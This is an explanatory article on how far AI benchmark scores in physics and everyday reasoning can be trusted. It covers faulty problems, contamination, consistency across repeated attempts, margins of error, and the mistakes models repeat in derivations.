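A few faulty problems can decide a ranking when all the models score about 95%. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the cleaning and second afterward. They also propose a way to find faults that needs only a table of which models solved which problems. Models with high overall scores should solve a sound problem more often than models with low ones, so a problem is suspect if the better models do worse on it. When they tried this on nine benchmarks, experts confirmed up to 84% of the flagged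 problems as faulty.

This method suits large public sets with many published results. It would work badly on the expert-written physics benchmarks, because a model filter selects problems that every model fails, and those have no pattern of right and wrong answers to analyze. CritPt's evaluation service also reports only overall scores, so outsiders lack the per-problem results the method needs.

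### Choosing a source

Publicly sourced problems have fewer errors than expert-written ones, though this depends on careful copying. In *BenchMarker* (2026), Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues tested this more broadly by using language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that educators follow when writing exams, such as having one correct answer and plausible wrong ones. In the four benchmarks built from student exams, 25–64% of the problems broke at least two rules, compared with 77–100% in the other eight.

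Most of those eight came from crowdworkers or automatic generation, so they provide little evidence about problems written by physicists. SuperGPQA, which experts wrote with help from models, is the closest to an expert-written science set, and 77% of its problems broke at least two rules. The automatic judges agreed only moderately with human annotators, and many violations are harmless, since a problem with its numerical options out of order still has a correct answer.

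Contamination is a reason to prefer new problems. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for each problem and found 45% of the MMLU sample online, compared with 6% of the SuperGPQA sample. Models scored 85% on the MMLU problems that were online and 75% on the rest, though part of that gap may be because widely copied problems are easier. Gema and colleagues found a clearer sign of memorization in law and formal logic, where some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty problems as on sound ones. A model that reasons well should rarely match the key when the key is wrong.

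Correcting a benchmark's answer key doesn't help with contamination. Balepur and colleagues found 44% of MMLU-Redux online, almost the same share as for the original MMLU. Rewriting the problems helps, but it can introduce errors. They found only 24% of MMLU-Pro online, a harder version with additional answer options written by language models, but the share of problems in which a supposedly wrong option was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one problem about the change in an element's atomic number, the keyed answer is "zero" and one of the added wrong options is "does not change".

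Expert-written problems also distinguish models better. On the corrected public physics sets, the three leading models all scored between 85% and 95%, too close to distinguish them reliably. On the corrected CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.5%, Claude Fable 5 78.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.6% and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B 28.2%. These gaps are partly due to tools, which Gemini and Qwen didn't have. Without correction, the advantage of expert-written problems would be much smaller, because GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 32.3% and Qwen 5.4%.

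Research problems also take more work to check. On MMLU, Yue and Vance used models to narrow 5,406 problems to 69 for people to settle. On CritPt, the physicists had to derive the answers themselves, and the team could find no suitable reviewer for 14 of the 70 problems. A benchmark maker with a fixed budget can therefore pay to check many exam problems or a few research problems. Skipping the checks on a large set of research problems saves money but can leave many errors. Ansari and colleagues found that 43% of the HLE-Physics problems were faulty.

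Course material that instructors have already tested, as in CFE-Bench, might offer a compromise between expert-written and publicly sourced problems, but nobody appears to have audited it in the way the six physics sets were audited.

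## How far a score can be trusted

Once physicists have fixed the errors in a benchmark, its score is a fair count of right answers. Someone with a new physics problem still can't predict from the score how the model will do on it, because a score of 87.5% could come from a model that always fails the same eighth of the problems or from one that occasionally fails on any of them.

### Solved once or solved every time

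Ansari and colleagues report GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy over four attempts (mean@4) and the share of problems it solved at least once (pass@4), but not the share it solved every time (pass^4). They also count the problems on which the judge accepted fewer than two of the four answers, and the three figures together are enough to work out a narrow range for pass^4.

On the corrected CritPt, the model solved 42 to 45 of the 54 problems on all four attempts. The judge accepted 189 of its 216 answers. The model never solved 3 problems and solved another 3 exactly once, so the other 48 problems account for 186 accepted answers out of a possible 192. Each of those 48 has at most two misses, so the 6 misses fall on three to six problems.

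The same arithmetic works for the other five benchmarks.

| Corrected benchmark | Average accuracy | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-Physics | 94.6% | 95.9% | 91–93% |
| UGPhysics | 92.1% | 93.9% | 89–90% |
| PHYBench | 90.2% | 95.4% | 79–86% |
| CritPt | 87.5% | 94.4% | 78–83% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 87.2% | 98.0% | 71–80% |
| HLE-Physics | 78.7% | 91.4% | 56–70% |

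If the model had an independent 87.5% chance of solving each CritPt problem on each attempt, it would solve only 59% of them on all four attempts. The actual share is about 80%, so most of the failures fall on the same few problems. The HLE-Physics results are more worrying, because a physicist who asked each question four times would get at least one wrong answer on 30–44% of them.

Rankings can also depend on the measure. On the corrected HLE-Physics, the small, fast model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 78.5% of the problems at least once, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 74.1%. But Gemini was right in 64.9% of its attempts, and GLM-5.3-Flash in only 51.1%. Only a user who can recognize a right answer would benefit from GLM-5.3-Flash solving more problems at least once. GLM-5.3-Flash had tools and Gemini didn't, so these scores don't compare the models on equal terms.

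CritPt counts a problem as "consistently solved" if a model succeeds in at least four of five attempts. This is a little looser than pass^k because it allows one failure, but it still filters out most lucky successes. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem meets the standard 92% of the time, compared with 19% for a model with a 50% chance and 3% for one with a 30% chance. The corrected results come from four attempts, so they don't include an equivalent figure. The 78–83% above is a stricter count, since it allows no failures.

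### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Google DeepMind applied this stricter standard to questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 544 prompts for tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 of its answers are correct, from four attempts at each prompt.

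The five best models got 96–98% of the prompts right on a single attempt, and each solved every family at least once. They got full credit for an average of 85.8% of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra got full credit for the most families, 92.4%, compared with 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest of the 18 models.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts. If its errors were spread evenly and independently, it would get all 16 answers right for only 70% of the families. It did so for 92.4%, so its errors cluster on particular questions, as in physics.

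These scores shouldn't be read as the models' reliability on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter was mild, but it removed the questions that the models always got right. Faisal reports that four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, less than the best models. The raters' score is probably somewhat high, because a question stayed in the set only if at least three of the four answered it correctly. It is hard to say how bad 85.8% is without knowing how many families a person gets entirely right.

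Wrong reference answers probably don't explain much of the shortfall, because the best models matched the reference answers for every family at least once. Ambiguous questions could explain some of it, since a model might choose the intended reading on one attempt and another on the next.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, breaks this down: 31% of the wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounting objects. More reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with errors on text. The corrected physics scores don't measure how well models read images, because the Yale audit left out problems that contained them, 28 from Humanity's Last Exam and 549 from PRISM-Physics. A model that scores 90% on text problems could do much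 worse when it has to read a circuit diagram or a plot.

### How many problems a score rests on

The problems in a benchmark are a sample of the many that its makers could have set, and a different sample would give a different score. For a score $p$ on $n$ problems, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model scores 87.5% on 54 problems, the margin of error is 8.8 points, so its accuracy on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from the high seventies to the mid-nineties. At the same score, the margin would be 6 points with 116 problems and 1.3 points with 2,500. Halving the margin takes four times as many problems.

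Running each problem four times adds little information, because a model that solves a problem once usually solves it again. From the counts in the previous example, the margin on CritPt is about 8 points. It would be 4.4 points if all 216 answers were independent. Evaluators should therefore treat the problem, not the attempt, as the unit when they calculate the margin. Google DeepMind's researchers did this with a *bootstrap*, which Rojas describes. They drew whole families at random, with repeats, and recalculated the score 10,000 times to see how much it varied.

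Comparing two models adds a second source of error. On the corrected CritPt, Claude Fable 5 scored 78.2%, 9.3 points below GPT-5.6-Sol. If the two had attempted separate sets of 54 problems, the margin on the difference would be 14 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33-point gap is about twice its margin of 16 points and is almost certainly real, though part of it may be due to tools that Gemini didn't have.

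When both models attempt the same problems, a more sensitive test is possible. Problems that both solve or both miss carry no information about which model is better, so only the others matter. If model A solves $b$ problems that model B misses, and B solves $c$ that A misses, a rough rule is that the difference is more than chance if

$$|b-c| > 2\sqrt{b+c}$$

A lead of five problems can therefore be stronger or weaker evidence. If the leading model solved 10 problems that the other missed, and missed 5 that the other solved, the threshold is 7.7 and the lead could well be luck. If those counts are 5 and 0, the threshold is 4.5 and the lead is borderline. Readers can check this only when evaluators publish the result for each problem, which CritPt's grading service doesn't do.

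A score's confidence interval accounts only for chance in which problems were chosen, not for errors in the problems. If two of CritPt's 54 reference answers were wrong, a model that solved both problems correctly would score 3.7 percentage points too low.

Scores are also comparable only if they come from the same version of a benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original CritPt, Humanity's Last Exam and SciCode as legacy tests. Its index instead uses the hard subset of a second version of CritPt and a set called HLE-Diamond. A model that scores lower on the hard subset than its predecessor did on the original CritPt isn't necessarily worse than its predecessor.

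### Mistakes that return on every attempt

After the corrections, Ansari and colleagues examined the 45 problems on which GPT-5.6-Sol had fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. They found three recurring patterns but don't count how many of the 45 problems fit each one.

Sometimes the model did the physics correctly but answered a slightly different question. For example, it added the reciprocals of the symmetry factors instead of the factors themselves. In a problem about sodium light passing through two slits, its expression was equivalent to the reference answer except that it used the wavelength the problem told it to exclude.

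Other answers were right for most of the cases a problem allowed, but not all. In one CMT-Benchmark problem, the model accepted a statement that a certain system of electrons is superconducting, but the problem allowed the rate at which electrons hop between sites to be zero. Electrons that can't hop can still form pairs, but they can't carry a current, so the system isn't a superconductor. In a CritPt problem about how light makes particles interact, the model left out the complex phase of the numbers that describe each particle's response, and that phase can reverse the sign of the interaction.

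The model also used correct results where they don't apply. In a Humanity's Last Exam problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model used the motion of the center of mass to reason about where the fragments land. The center of mass continues along the original path only while all the fragments are in the air.

For example, suppose a shell 20 m above the ground is moving horizontally at 30 m/s when it splits into equal halves, one thrown upward and the other downward, each at 15 m/s. Taking gravity as 10 m/s², the lower half lands after 1 second, 30 m away, and the upper half after 4 seconds, 120 m away. The average of the two landing points is 75 m, but the intact shell would have landed at 60 m.

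In another problem, from mathematical physics, the model took a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity. The sign is correct for the paper's quantity but not for the one in the problem.

The model made the wavelength, superconductor, light and projectile mistakes on all four attempts, and the minus-sign mistake on three of four. Many users check an answer by asking again to see if it changes. That catches random slips but not mistakes like these, which the model repeats. A better check is to consider what the problem allows and what conditions a borrowed formula needs, then test an extreme case, such as zero hopping.

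### Losing a result in a long derivation

Gao and colleagues studied why Google's Gemini 3 Flash fails on long problems in CFE-Bench, their benchmark of university course problems. They looked only at problems the model had failed, 126 with text alone and 70 with images, and broke the instructors' solutions into steps, each a short question with a checkable answer.

One of their examples takes 11 steps. A slab of slightly conducting material, with thickness $s$, permittivity $\varepsilon$ and conductivity $\sigma$, lies between two metal plates that a wire connects. At the start, the slab has an even charge density $\rho_0$. The task is to find the current in the wire. The charge decays at a rate set by $\tau = \varepsilon/\sigma$, and the current per unit area is the sum of a conduction term and a term from the changing electric field:

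$$\frac{i(t)}{A} = \frac{\sigma s}{2\varepsilon}\rho_0 e^{-t/\tau} + \frac{s}{2}\left(-\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\rho_0 e^{-t/\tau}\right) = 0$$

The two terms cancel, so no current flows. A solver who drops the minus sign when differentiating the charge density gets a current that starts at $A\sigma s\rho_0/\varepsilon$ and decays. That result looks reasonable, and no later step in the derivation would reveal the mistake.

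Gao and colleagues gave the model the correct answers to all the earlier steps and asked it to do only the next one. It was right about 80–90% of the time, and they conclude that it mostly has the knowledge that individual steps require. But the instructors' solutions to the failed text problems have 10.9 steps on average. If a model gets each of 11 steps right 85% of the time, independently, it completes the whole derivation only 17% of the time, and at 90% per step only 31%. An error rate of 10–20% per step is therefore enough to explain many of the failures, even if the model knows how to do each step.

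They then asked for the final answer and gave the model different kinds of help. Listing the questions for the first several steps helped less than listing them with their answers. The difference was largest for steps in the middle of a solution, where several earlier results have to be combined. A single step with its answer helped nearly as much as a long list of questions without answers, while a single question without its answer helped little. The model apparently had less trouble identifying the next calculation than doing it correctly and using the result in later steps.

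The model's solutions were also longer, averaging 12.2 steps on the text problems compared with the instructors' 10.7. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra steps create more chances for error. The evidence for this is weak, because solutions that reached the right answer were also longer than the instructors', by 1.3 steps compared with 1.7 for those that did not.

Someone using a model for a long calculation would do well to check an intermediate result, such as a limit, a sign or a number that an independent program can confirm. A correct intermediate result seems to help the model more than a detailed plan does.

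### From set problems to open ones

Unlike research problems, benchmark problems are guaranteed to have an answer and to include the information needed to find it. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using the same kind of setup that has succeeded on open problems in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and didn't fully solve any of the problems. The paper mentions this only briefly in its conclusion and gives no count of problems or attempts, so it is useful as a report from experienced physicists but not as a measurement.

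AI systems have helped disprove the unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial maps can be reversed. Kelly and colleagues also cite progress on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

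These successes are the best results from many attempts. On one set of 68 conjectures, GPT-6 Astra settled two in a single benchmark run, one with a counterexample and one with a proof. Each took about 15 hours and cost between $200 and $250. Over all its attempts, it settled five, at a total computing cost of over $220,000. The same model scored 98% on TheoPhysEval's research-level physics problems. A model can therefore score near 100% on problems with known answers and still solve only a few percent of problems without them.

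A low success rate is acceptable in mathematics because a program can check each proof. If an agent produces 50 wrong proofs and one right one, the checker finds the right one. It rejects any proof that applies a theorem whose conditions don't hold, which is the kind of mistake GPT-5.6-Sol made with the exploding projectile. In theoretical physics, someone also has to decide which effects to neglect and which model fits the situation, and no program can certify those choices. The share of problems solved at least once is therefore a reasonable guide to what AI can do in mathematics, but in physics the reliability of a single attempt matters more.

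AI has contributed to physics research, mostly with experts guiding it or checking the results. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff on solving an open problem in theoretical physics with AI-assisted discovery, and one by Guevara, Lupsasca and others showing that a class of gluon interactions doesn't vanish. Models also do well in data analysis when a program can score the result. In Avanesyan and colleagues' tests, for example, some models beat published methods.

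Results are poorer when an agent has to run a whole project. Research & Development World reports that agents given six days and a budget of $3,000 each competently reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' feedback, and their papers earned reject and strong-reject scores. Benchmark problems with a fixed answer don't test these skills, because the problem's writer has already chosen a question worth asking.
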